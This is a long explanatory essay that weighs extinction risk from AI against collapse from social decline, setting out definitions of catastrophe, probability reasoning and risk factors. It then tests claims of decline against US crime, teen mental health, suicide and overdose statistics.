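# Comparing extinction from AI with collapse from social decline

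## What is being compared

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Prominent researchers and company heads in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that their technology could cause it. A common answer is that people will ruin themselves first through social decline, meaning a sustained worsening of measured conditions such as family formation, safety, mental health and trust. Those who give this answer believe that falling birth rates, crime, loneliness and weakening ties are already under way, while an AI that kills everyone remains a conjecture. The two dangers are hard to compare because the two sides often have different outcomes in mind.

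The best-known expression of the fear of AI is a sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and a person could sign it and still think population decline is the bigger danger.

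Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, holds roughly that pair of views. In a July 2021 post reported by Fortune (2021), he called population collapse "potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization". On 26 August 2022 (the date given in Business Standard's *Population collapse due to low birth rates a bigger risk than climate*), he called it "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". Neither post mentions AI, but Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022) paraphrases him as ranking low fertility above an AI takeover. Yet Fakti's *Elon Musk warns of risk of extinction of humanity* reports that he puts the risk of extinction from advanced AI at around 10% to 20%.

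A 2019 conversation in Shanghai between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, who co-founded the Chinese retailer Alibaba, is closer to how people usually have this dispute. According to the BBC's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma disagree about AI's threat*, Ma told the audience not to worry about the machines, but agreed with Musk that a shrinking population would bring serious trouble. Musk said population collapse would be the world's biggest problem in 20 years, "assuming" a benevolent future with AI. That condition is easily dropped when he is quoted, but it means he was ranking only the problems that would remain if AI went well.

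Low fertility can be seen as a threat to societies or to the whole species. Fertility is below replacement when women have too few children for each generation to match the size of the last. In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell called this "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, rejects the extinction claim outright but accepts that underpopulation could make life unpleasant in some countries.

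### The outcomes

Musk's recent posts show how easily the outcomes are confused. In September 2026, he responded to a US Census Bureau report on ageing by writing "Humanity is dying out", according to OK!'s *'Humanity Is Dying Out'* (2026). But the Bureau expects the world to have about 10.2 billion people in 2060, up from roughly 8.1 billion in 2025. In October he wrote that "entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever", which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026) presented alongside fertility figures for Italy and Japan. A culture can vanish while its members' descendants live on elsewhere, so this prediction differs both from his September one and from a prediction that civilization will end.

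In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sort catastrophes by which of three things survive: people, the capacity to run a civilization, and human influence over the future. They devised the scheme for AI, but it works just as well for social decline.

*Extinction* means that no humans survive. A disaster that killed billions but spared a few scattered communities would not qualify. Anyone who predicts extinction from any cause therefore has a heavy burden of proof, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Something that destroyed the world's institutions would also have to kill everyone who could survive without them.

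*Civilizational collapse* is a large and lasting loss of societies' economic, technical and political capacity. It is recoverable if the survivors or their descendants can rebuild, and irreversible if they have permanently lost the means to do so. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Recovery does not require restoring today's institutions, since a different but workable civilization would also count. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* retells an extreme case from the end of a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a nuclear war kills 99 per cent of humanity but might still leave survivors able to rebuild some sort of civilization.

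*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over their future. It could happen without a disaster if people handed one decision after another to automated systems and eventually had no way to take them back. This outcome belongs almost entirely to the AI side of the comparison, because social decline can leave people badly governed, but they would still be governed by other people.

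*Slow decline* is a process in which conditions worsen or the population shrinks over generations, with no sudden break. It could level off or reverse, but it could also lead to one of the other outcomes, such as collapse, or extinction if births stayed too low everywhere for long enough.

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. This definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) adopt it in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. It includes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and they interpret it as also including permanent social or technological stagnation. On that reading, a social decline that ended in permanent stagnation would qualify even without a collapse. A recoverable collapse does not qualify, however many people it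 kills.

### Why the endpoint decides the answer

Suppose someone says that social collapse is likelier than extinction from AI. That can be true while extinction from social decline remains much less likely than extinction from AI. The chance of extinction through social decline has two parts:

P(extinction through decline) = P(collapse) × P(extinction, given collapse) + P(extinction with no collapse first)

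In an invented example covering one century, social decline has a 20% chance of causing a collapse, one such collapse in a thousand kills everyone, and the last term is zero. Extinction through social decline then has a probability of 0.02%. If extinction from AI has a probability of 1%, collapse is 20 times as likely as extinction from AI, and extinction through social decline is one-fiftieth as likely. With the other figures unchanged, more than one collapse in twenty would have to kill everyone for extinction through social decline to be more likely than extinction from AI.

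Extinction is arguably too narrow a test, since permanent ruin would be nearly as bad. A broader test has to apply to both risks, but in much of the informal argument people broaden only one. If one collapse in ten is irreversible, for example, the figure for social decline rises to about 2%, which is higher than the 1% for AI extinction. The AI figure must then also include permanent disempowerment and any irreversible collapse that AI causes.

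The period matters too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction by a given date is different from avoiding it forever. A population that shrinks by a steady fraction each generation takes many generations to disappear, so low fertility could pose almost no risk of extinction this century and still cause it eventually if fertility never rose.

### The social-decline argument, premise by premise

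Written out in full, the argument that people will ruin themselves before AI does has six premises.

1. **The indicators are getting worse.** Long records bear on this, provided that officials counted the same thing in the same way throughout. Often they did not. Ascertainment, meaning how cases come to be counted, can change while the true number of cases stands still. It also matters whether the indicators move together. If births and crime both fell, "decline" would be a poor name for the pair.

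2. **The worsening will persist.** A trend line cannot show this without some account of what drives it. Berger (2022), in *Elon Musk might have it backwards*, suggests that despair about the climate is one cause of low birth rates, and cites a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in which about 39% reported hesitating to have children because of climate change. In an American survey that she also cites, money was a chief deterrent. Fears and childcare costs can both change. A cause that grew stronger as births fell would be much better support for the premise.

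3. **It breaks institutions.** Here the evidence is historical: whether states that failed had worsening indicators beforehand, how many states with equally bad indicators survived, and which way the causation ran, since a failing state also produces crime and broken families. Strain is easier to find than breakage. The US pension system, Social Security, had 3.43 workers per beneficiary in 2000 and 2.65 in 2025, according to OK!, and its trustees expect the reserves for retirement and survivor benefits to run out in late 2032. Income would then cover about 78% of scheduled benefits. That would be a painful cut, and a long way from the failure of a state.

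4. **The breakdown spreads worldwide.** What counts here is how alike the trends are across regions, and whether one country's troubles drag others down. Italy's fertility rate fell to 1.14 children per woman in 2025, yet IBTimes UK notes that its population held roughly steady because immigrants made up for most of the missing births. The world as a whole has no such outside supply. On fertility this premise has real support: in 2023 over 71% of people lived in countries at or below replacement, up from 45% a decade earlier. Crime, mental illness and distrust would each need a showing of their own.

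5. **Recovery fails.** Past collapses are the obvious evidence, along with what survivors would need in the way of numbers, knowledge and resources. For an irreversible collapse, no society anywhere could ever rebuild. For extinction, every last community would have to die out, including any whose members went on having large families.

6. **The whole chain is more probable than the AI chain.** Only estimates of both chains could support this, and they would have to share an endpoint and a period.

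The first five premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. At 50% each, the total falls to about 3%. This arithmetic can mislead, because a critic can make almost any story look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and because the product covers only one route when there may be several.

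Low fertility could lead to extinction directly, without any institution breaking down first. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, the economist Robin Hanson calls it "a trivial fact" that with average fertility below replacement "we will shrink and go extinct". The arithmetic is right if the shortfall never ends, so the argument depends on whether low fertility would persist, and whether it would do so everywhere. Crime, loneliness and mental illness have no such direct route, so anyone who expects extinction from them has to defend the longer argument that runs through institutional breakdown.

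AI scenarios need the same scrutiny. Sienicki and Sienicki break one family of them into six stages: a hazardous process, real effects in the world, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilization-scale catastrophe, and failed recovery. They require separate evidence for each transition. An AI system's excellent performance on a cognitive task is not evidence for the whole sequence, just as a decade of bad crime figures is not evidence that the state will collapse.

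### Direct causes and risk factors

Social decline might itself destroy humanity, but it could also make other dangers worse. Ord made this second idea precise and explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. An asteroid is a direct existential risk because its impact could itself destroy humanity or its potential. A risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one itself.

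Ord estimates the size of a risk factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that removing it would eliminate about a tenth of the risk over the next century, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is between one and two percentage points, far more than he assigns to asteroids. He calls conditions that lower the risk "security factors" and thinks better education may be one.

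Much of what people mean by social decline fits this description better than that of a direct cause. Distrust, for example, might make a government slower to contain a pandemic, or less able to agree with a rival on limits to a weapon. If so, the sixth premise has a problem, because risk factors overlap with the risks they increase. Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is 1%, but would be 0.9% in a society with healthier institutions. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is risk from both AI and social decline. It can't be assigned to only one of them, so a tally that treats them as competing risks will either count it twice or omit it.

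AI can also be both a direct cause and a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing and near-term systems already act as risk factors, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states, even without human-level intelligence.

The concept of a risk factor is easy to misuse, and Ord warned that it could be "dangerous". Nearly everything people care about affects existential risk somehow, so anyone can call a favourite cause a risk factor without further argument. He also doubted scenarios that require two separate disasters to coincide, because two events that each have a one in a hundred chance have a one in ten thousand chance of both happening, unless one makes the other more likely. Anyone who claims that social decline is an important risk factor therefore needs to identify the danger, explain the mechanism and give some idea of the size of the effect. They also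 need to show that decline would raise the risk rather than lower it, since an ageing and stagnant world might handle emergencies badly but might also be slower to build the technologies that cause them.

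## How to check a claim that society is getting worse, with crime as the example

The social-decline argument starts from the premise that social indicators are getting worse. Many people accept this before seeing any figures because they already believe that people treat one another worse than they used to. That belief is poor evidence, since people have held it at about the same rate in good decades and bad ones. Records are better evidence, though they can also mislead. Crime is a useful example because Americans have counted it for a long time and by several methods.

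### Why the impression of decline is weak evidence

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, searched polling archives for questions about whether people had become more moral or less. They found 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, a majority said that morality had declined. Pollsters asked another 58 questions of 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, and a majority saw decline on 86% of them. In several of Mastroianni and Gilbert's own surveys, both liberals and conservatives saw decline, though conservatives saw more.

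The share of Americans reporting a decline did not change detectably over those 70 years, although violent crime rose steeply and later fell. If a majority would report decline in about 84% of polls whether or not there was one, a poll with that result should not change your estimate.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested separately whether behaviour had actually become worse. Pollsters have long asked people about the present without mentioning the past, for instance whether anyone had assaulted or mugged them in the last 12 months, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a line. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 such questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The answers barely changed over time. On average, the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in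 them, and less than 0.2% in 33 samples from other countries.

"The Illusion of Moral Decline" proposes that biased exposure and biased memory together explain the gap between belief and reported behaviour. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, and the media supply plenty of bad news, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones or become less painful, so the past looks better than it was.

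If that is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, because most of their information about them is good, and when they judge times before they were born, because they have no memories of them. Both predictions held. In one experiment, 283 participants thought people in general had become worse between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they had personally known throughout that period had improved. In another, 387 participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at various dates, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, 5.13 for the year of birth and 5.14 for 20 years before that. Participants therefore seemed to believe the decline had started at about the time they were born. Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, reran this one and gave it full marks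 for replicability in *Report #10*. Mastroianni and Gilbert say only that the results make their mechanism a viable candidate, since other causes could produce the same pattern.

The evidence that behaviour has not become worse is weaker. Scott Alexander challenged this claim in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* because most of the 107 questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, while people who miss the past usually have an earlier time in mind. By Alexander's count, only one series goes back to the 1960s. In it, people said whether they would be afraid to walk alone at night near home, and the share who said yes hardly changed (34% then, 37% now) although violent crime became about two and a half times as common. One possible reason is that people who felt unsafe moved to the suburbs, where they felt safe again.

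Alexander also objected that the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years, and that the paper counts this as negligible. He suspected that the statistic made a large change look small, and a calculation supports this. If a share falls evenly by 15 points, its variance across the period is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers, with an average of 37.5% saying yes, is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8%, the figure Alexander found on a chart of the trust data. The percentage is small because people's answers vary so much within any one year. By the same method, 0.3% corresponds to a change of about nine points, so the flat average does not rule out moderate declines in particular kinds of behaviour.

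Alexander's other objection is that moral standards change. He notes that between 1940 and 2020 American church membership fell from about 75% to 50%, and marijuana use rose from 4% to 49%. Someone who learned morality in 1940 would see a real decline by the standards of that time. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out topics whose moral importance is disputed, such as church attendance, so their data cannot be used to test this objection. But if Alexander is right, every generation will see a decline by the standards it grew up with, even if its society is flourishing. The impression would then be accurate by those standards but would not help predict a breakdown.

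People may also fail to notice that a problem is shrinking because they broaden their definition of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had participants pick out blue dots from a mix of blue and purple ones. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants started calling purple dots blue. Similarly, as threatening faces and unethical requests became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening and innocuous requests as unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

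Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a picture for a rare target usually become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and miss more of the real ones. The participants in the dot experiment also weren't judging a whole country. Still, "violence" and "abuse" are easy words to stretch, and a person who stretches them may feel surrounded by violence even as it declines. An official statistic at least has a written definition that others can check.

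### The checklist

Nine questions will catch most of the errors people make with records of social conditions.

1. What exactly do the figures count? "Crime" and "family breakdown" cover many things, and those can move in opposite directions.
2. Did the definition stay the same throughout?
3. Did ascertainment stay the same? More reporting, more screening or better software can all add recorded cases.
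4. Are the figures rates or counts? A growing population produces more of almost everything.
5. Did the age structure change? Young adults commit more crimes than pensioners, so an ageing country can become safer without anyone behaving better.
6. Would another start date give another answer?
7. Which countries do the figures cover?
8. Does a second source, gathered independently, agree?
9. How big is the change compared with past swings?

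The questions apply equally to good news, which is worth remembering with crime, since the latest American figures are very good.

### Crime in the United States

According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the murder rate rose from 5.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020. It was still 6.6 in 2022, then fell to 6.0 in 2023, 5.1 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025. The 2025 rate equals the rates of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. Preliminary counts for the first half of 2026 show 23% fewer murders than in the same months of 2025.

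Overall crime is mostly theft. Of about 6.4 million violent and property offences in the FBI's 2025 estimates, more than four in five were property crimes, and murders were so few that doubling them would have raised the total by about 0.2%. A trend in overall crime therefore shows little about murder. Murder is the easiest violent crime to track, because few killings go unrecorded, but it can move differently from other violence. In *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, Lopez and Boxerman (2026) found that the homicide rate in 30 large cities was 31% lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2019. Aggravated assault, meaning an attack with a deadly weapon or one that causes or threatens serious injury, was only 3% lower in the 21 cities with figures. Much of the improvement since 2019 is therefore a drop in the share of serious attacks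 that end in death, rather than a drop in the number of attacks.

A recorded crime rate can rise because the definition of the crime changed. The FBI widened its definition of rape in 2013, and the recorded rate went from 26.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013. Comparing 2012 with 2025 therefore shows a 34% increase, even though the 2025 rate of 36.1 is the lowest so far under the new definition.

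Changes in definition also affect claims about record lows. The Council on Criminal Justice expects 2025 to have the lowest homicide rate since at least 1900. Going back that far requires joining the FBI's figures to public health data from before 1930. Poynter (2026) explains that the public health data count all homicides, including justifiable ones, which the FBI leaves out. In Kaste (2026), *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher adds that the health agency's series includes a few years in the 1950s with slightly lower rates than 2025. It is safer to say that 2025 had the lowest rate since 1936, tied with two years in the 1950s.

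Police can record only the crimes they learn about. In 2024, victims or others reported 73% of robberies to the police but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. If victims became more willing to report rape, the police figures would rise even if rape did not. The FBI also warns against comparing 2021 with any other year, because it switched to a more detailed recording system that year and few police agencies had adopted it. That year was near the peak of the wave, and its murder rate is 6.5 in the FBI's table but 6.8 in Asher's own index, which Kaste cites.

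The government's National Crime Victimization Survey recently went through a similar change. It covers crimes experienced by a national sample of people aged 12 or over, whether or not they told the police. In January 2025 it moved fully to a new questionnaire, designed to help people remember more incidents. The old questionnaire gave a property crime rate of 97.6 per 1,000 households for 2024. The new one gave 138.0 for the same year and 111.2 for 2025, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*. Property crime therefore fell by 19% when measured with the new questionnaire in both years, but comparing the old 2024 figure with the new 2025 one would wrongly suggest a 14% rise.

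The number of police officers assaulted on duty reached a ten-year high of 90,178 in 2025, up 62% from 2016, according to FBI figures. The later figures also cover more officers, so the increase per 100 officers is 48%. That is still a large rise, and it supports the claim that order is declining. The murder rate, by contrast, was the same in 2025 as in 1955, although the number of murders was about twice as high because the population had about doubled.

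The FBI does not adjust its crime rates for age. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency, adjusts the state figures on its page *Homicide Mortality* so that a state does not appear less violent just because its residents are older. Ageing cannot explain a fall of 18.5% in one year, because the population's age hardly changes in that time. It could explain some of the difference between two dates decades apart.

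Aggravated assault shows how much the start year of a comparison matters. In 2025 the rate was 238.0 per 100,000. The changes below all come from the same FBI series.

| Start year | Rate in that year | Change to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 291.7 | down 18% |
| 2011 | 241.3 | down 1% |
| 2013 | 229.0 | up 4% |
| 2022 | 272.6 | down 13% |

Whether crime appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the start and end dates chosen. The rate of serious assaults fell until 2013, rose gradually to a peak in 2022 and has since come most of the way back down. A writer could therefore correctly report a fall of almost a fifth since 2006 or a rise since 2013. The murder rate rose by half between 2014 and 2022, but by 2025 it was below its 2014 level.

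**Other countries.** All these figures come from the United States, which is unusually violent for a rich country. Canada's homicide rate is 1.9, less than half the American rate. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told Kaste that other developed countries had no comparable surge in crime during the pandemic, so he attributes the American surge to the upheaval after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 and to the reduction in policing that followed. A Seattle-area prosecutor in the same report blames the pandemic itself, which closed schools and left people out of work. Lopez and Boxerman decline to name a single cause for the later fall. Whatever the cause of the surge, other rich countries went through the pandemic without a similar rise in killings, so it is poor evidence of a general breakdown in modern societies.

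Several counts show that homicide fell sharply in 2025. Lauer (2026), in *‘It’s a dramatic drop to an absolutely astonishing level’*, reports a fall of 21% in 35 cities, close to the FBI's national figure. But both counts rely on police data, so any police error would affect both. Death certificates are a better check because doctors, coroners and medical examiners fill them in. USAFacts' *Analyst notes* (2026) compares 24 years of FBI homicide rates with the CDC's, which come from death certificates. The CDC's rate was higher in every year with comparable data, partly because it includes justifiable killings and partly because states must report deaths, while police agencies may choose not to report crimes. The two rates mostly rose and fell together, which is what matters for a trend. The gap can be very large in single states. For Mississippi in 2024, the FBI counted 217 homicides and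 the CDC counted 538.

The second source is much less reassuring about nonfatal violence. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares police records with the victim survey. The violent crime rate in police records stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 per 1,000 people throughout the decade. In the survey, the rate of violent crime other than simple assault (an attack without a weapon or serious injury) was 6.8 in 2015, fell to 5.6 in 2020 and 2021, rose to 9.8 in 2022 and was 8.9 in 2024. Because the survey interviews only a sample, the true 2024 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7.4 to 10.4, but the rise since 2015 is statistically significant.

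Unreported crime cannot be the whole explanation, because the survey's rate for crimes that victims said the police knew about also rose, from 3.7 to 5.3. So the government's own data gave reasonable grounds to think that serious non-fatal violence became more common between 2015 and 2024. In 2025 the two sources moved in the same direction again, with the survey rate falling by 25% on the new questionnaire and the police rate by about 10%.

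**Past swings.** Homicide rose about 30% from 2019 to 2020, a jump that Lopez and Boxerman call historic. Kaste recalls that criminologists and law enforcement officials feared a "new normal" of violence. Anyone who ran the checklist in 2021 would have found a change that was large compared with past swings and visible in more than one source, and might reasonably, and correctly, have concluded that things were getting worse. But the increase was gone by 2024, and by 2025 the rate was lower than before it started. This reversal is a problem for the second premise of the social-decline argument, that the worsening will persist.

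The case for decline is even weaker over centuries than over decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite historical studies that found murder, rape, slavery and conquest have all become less common over the last few hundred years.

### What the public thought was happening

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. The share who said there was more peaked at 89% in 1992 and was 78% in 2022. By October 2026 it had fallen to 46%, one of the lowest readings since the question began in 1989, according to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds*. Nearly half the country still thought crime had risen, after one of its steepest falls on record.

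The public is sometimes right about crime. In 2022, most people said crime was rising, and the victim survey recorded a large increase that barely appeared in police records. But in 2023, 77% still said crime was rising, although the murder rate had started to fall and the survey showed no further increase.

Party loyalty strongly affects whether people say crime is rising. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 90% of Republicans said crime had risen, but by 2026, under Donald Trump, 35% did, according to Asher (2026) in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*. Over the same two years, the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%, while crime was falling. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that since at least George W. Bush's presidency, each party's voters have been more likely to see crime rising when the other party's president is in office.

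People also think crime is much worse in the country as a whole than where they live. In Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*, 49% called crime in the country extremely or very serious, but only 12% said that of their own area. The gap has averaged 43 points over 25 years. Crime does cluster in some neighbourhoods, so both answers could be partly right. But Mastroianni and Gilbert's mechanism would also produce this gap, since people know their own area first-hand and the rest of the country mainly from the news.

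### Crimes and countries the figures miss

Headline crime totals leave out some of the crimes people fear most. The FBI's property crime estimate covers burglary, larceny and vehicle theft but not fraud, which had nearly a million victims in police reports for 2025. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 70% of Americans worried at least occasionally about identity theft and 55% about scammers, compared with 22% about murder. If criminals are moving from burglary to fraud, the official fall in property crime overstates how much safer people's money has become.

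The victim survey captures some unreported offences, but it does not cover children under 12, homeless people, or people in prisons and other institutions, some of whom are at high risk. It also depends on victims being willing to tell an interviewer what happened. Reported crime has fallen recently, but not for every offence. Lopez and Boxerman found that reported sexual assault was 3% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and reported domestic violence was 8% higher, though only eight cities supplied domestic violence figures. Because so many victims of these crimes never go to the police, it is hard to tell whether more people suffered them or more victims reported them.

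American crime records also don't cover countries where violence has risen. Even a falling world average could hide places that have become far more dangerous, such as those under gang control or in a civil war. In those places, the claim that society is getting worse may be accurate. But the argument that humanity will destroy itself requires a worldwide breakdown, and a surge of violence in one or several countries would not amount to one, even if all the figures were accurate.

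## What the records show on mental health, isolation and marriage

Depression, loneliness and distrust are much harder to count than murders. Most evidence on them comes from survey answers or the codes doctors enter in hospital records, and either can change while people's lives stay the same. Marriages and divorces are easier to count, but the registers miss couples who never marry.

### Depression and distress among teenagers

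Most of the alarm about mental health concerns the young. In the CDC's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 40% of American high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2023, up from 30% a decade earlier but down from 42% in 2021 (Langreo, 2024, *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement*).

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health uses a stricter definition. It counts teenagers as having had a major depressive episode only if they felt depressed or lost interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. They must also have had other problems, such as poor sleep or recurrent thoughts of death (*Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year*, 2025, from SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and addiction services). About 20% of those aged 12 to 17 had an episode in 2021 and 15.4% in 2024, according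 to K-12 Dive, and 15.1% did in 2025, according to SAMHSA (2026). Serious thoughts of suicide fell from about 13% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, and the figure was 10.3% in 2025. Nearly all of the improvement came before 2025, and it may have stopped.

Other sources show improvement. The share of emergency visits involving a suspected suicide attempt fell by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds between 2021 and 2025 but rose among adults aged 26 and over, according to HealthDay's *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (2026). The share of Vermont high school students reporting poor mental health fell from about a third in 2023 to about a quarter in 2025, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *New Data Shows Promising Trends in Youth Mental Health and Substance Use* (2026). Maine CDC also reported a significant fall in persistent sadness in 2025. But many of these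 comparisons start in 2021, a very bad pandemic year, which makes later years look better.

Evidence that teenagers' mental health has really worsened dates from well before the pandemic. The psychologist Jean Twenge told the US Senate that clinical-level depression among American teenagers had doubled by 2019 (*The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops*, Twenge 2026). Between 2007 and 2017, the suicide rate rose from 0.9 to 2.5 per 100,000 among children aged 10 to 14, and from 6.7 to 11.8 among those aged 15 to 19. A change in how teenagers talk about their feelings could not easily explain the rise in suicides.

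The United States was not alone. The PISA study, which tests 15-year-olds around the world, also asks how satisfied they are with their lives. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and rose significantly only in South Korea. In Britain, about one young person in five now has a probable mental disorder, up from roughly one in ten in the early 2000s, according to the National Elf Service's *Mental health awareness*.

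The best evidence that the apparent worsening of teen mental health is an artifact comes from New Jersey. *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) examined every hospital visit in the state by patients aged 10 to 18 from 2008 to 2019. Suicide-related visits rose by half between 2014–15 and 2018–19, from 50.3 to 75.6 per 10,000 teenagers. Suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide) accounted for 24.9 of the 25.3 increase, while visits for self-harm and suicide attempts hardly changed.

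Two changes in medical practice fit the timing. In 2011 new federal guidelines recommended yearly depression screening for girls from the age of 12, and insurers soon had to pay for it. Diagnoses of suicidal ideation then rose, more among girls than boys. The coding rules also changed. When American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes in October 2015, its instructions barred them from recording suicidal ideation alongside a main diagnosis such as depression. Officials decided this was a mistake and told clinicians to record both from October 2016. The big jump came between 2016 and 2017, after the correction rather than after the switch. Extra diagnoses can also raise what an insurer pays, so hospitals had less reason to code every condition for uninsured teenagers, and there was no increase in that group.

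This is close to proof that one alarming data series reflected changes in paperwork, but it is weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Corredor-Waldron and Currie point out that youth suicides rose nationally but not in New Jersey, and suggest that the state's strict gun laws may be one reason. Billing rules also can't explain why more students report feeling "sad or hopeless" on a school questionnaire.

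Changes in how people understand their own feelings might explain that. In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", which is that campaigns to raise awareness of mental health increase reported illness in two ways. People recognise real problems they would once have missed, and they also begin to report mild distress as a symptom of disorder. Foulkes and Andrews also suggested that interpreting mild distress this way can make it worse. For example, someone who decides that ordinary nerves are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding whatever makes them nervous, and become more anxious as a result.

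Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, tested part of this idea. They randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to a workshop about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a workshop about sleep, or the ADHD workshop preceded by ten minutes on how expecting symptoms can make people notice them. Participants who took the plain ADHD workshop agreed substantially more with the statement "I believe I have ADHD" than those who took the sleep workshop, both afterwards and a week later. The ten-minute introduction halved this effect at first and eliminated it by the end of the week. Over that week, the workshops changed how strongly participants believed they had ADHD but not the symptoms they reported.

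That matters because the national drug use survey bases its depression figure on questions about symptoms, not labels. Some evidence suggests that messages can also affect reported feelings. *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who learned about the harms of loneliness described themselves as lonelier and sadder after time alone. But Andrews and Foulkes (2026), in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, say that their evidence was indirect and that the hypothesis still needs testing. Sayal and Hiller (2025), in *Are we overpathologising young people's mental health?*, see the opposite problem in clinics, which they believe miss many real cases. Recent figures also fit the hypothesis poorly, because reported depression fell even though awareness campaigns did not stop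 in 2021.

The rise in distress among American teenagers in the 2010s was probably real, though smaller than hospital records suggest, and some of it has since reversed.

### Suicide and overdose deaths

Across the whole American population, the age-adjusted suicide rate rose from 13.0 per 100,000 in 2014 to 14.0 in 2017 and was 13.7 in 2024, with no significant change after 2017, according to HealthDay's *Age-Adjusted Suicide Rate Increased From 2014 to 2017 and Then Plateaued* (2026). The 2024 rate was 32% higher than in 2000, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable, Rates Decrease Across Most Racial Groups* (2026), although the rate among people aged 15 to 34 had been falling since 2021.

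Provisional data show almost no change in US suicides in 2025. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 48,789, against 48,824 in 2024. A later count in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) shows a rise of nearly 250. Firearm suicides reached a record while suicides by other means kept falling, and firearms accounted for 57% of the total, up from 50% in 2015. A suicide rate therefore depends partly on the means available as well as on despair.

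Overdose deaths changed much more steeply, peaking at nearly 110,000 in 2022 and falling to about 70,000 in 2025, roughly the 2019 level, according to CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year amid a changing drug supply*. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports a further 12% fall in the year to March 2026, though deaths rose in 430 counties.

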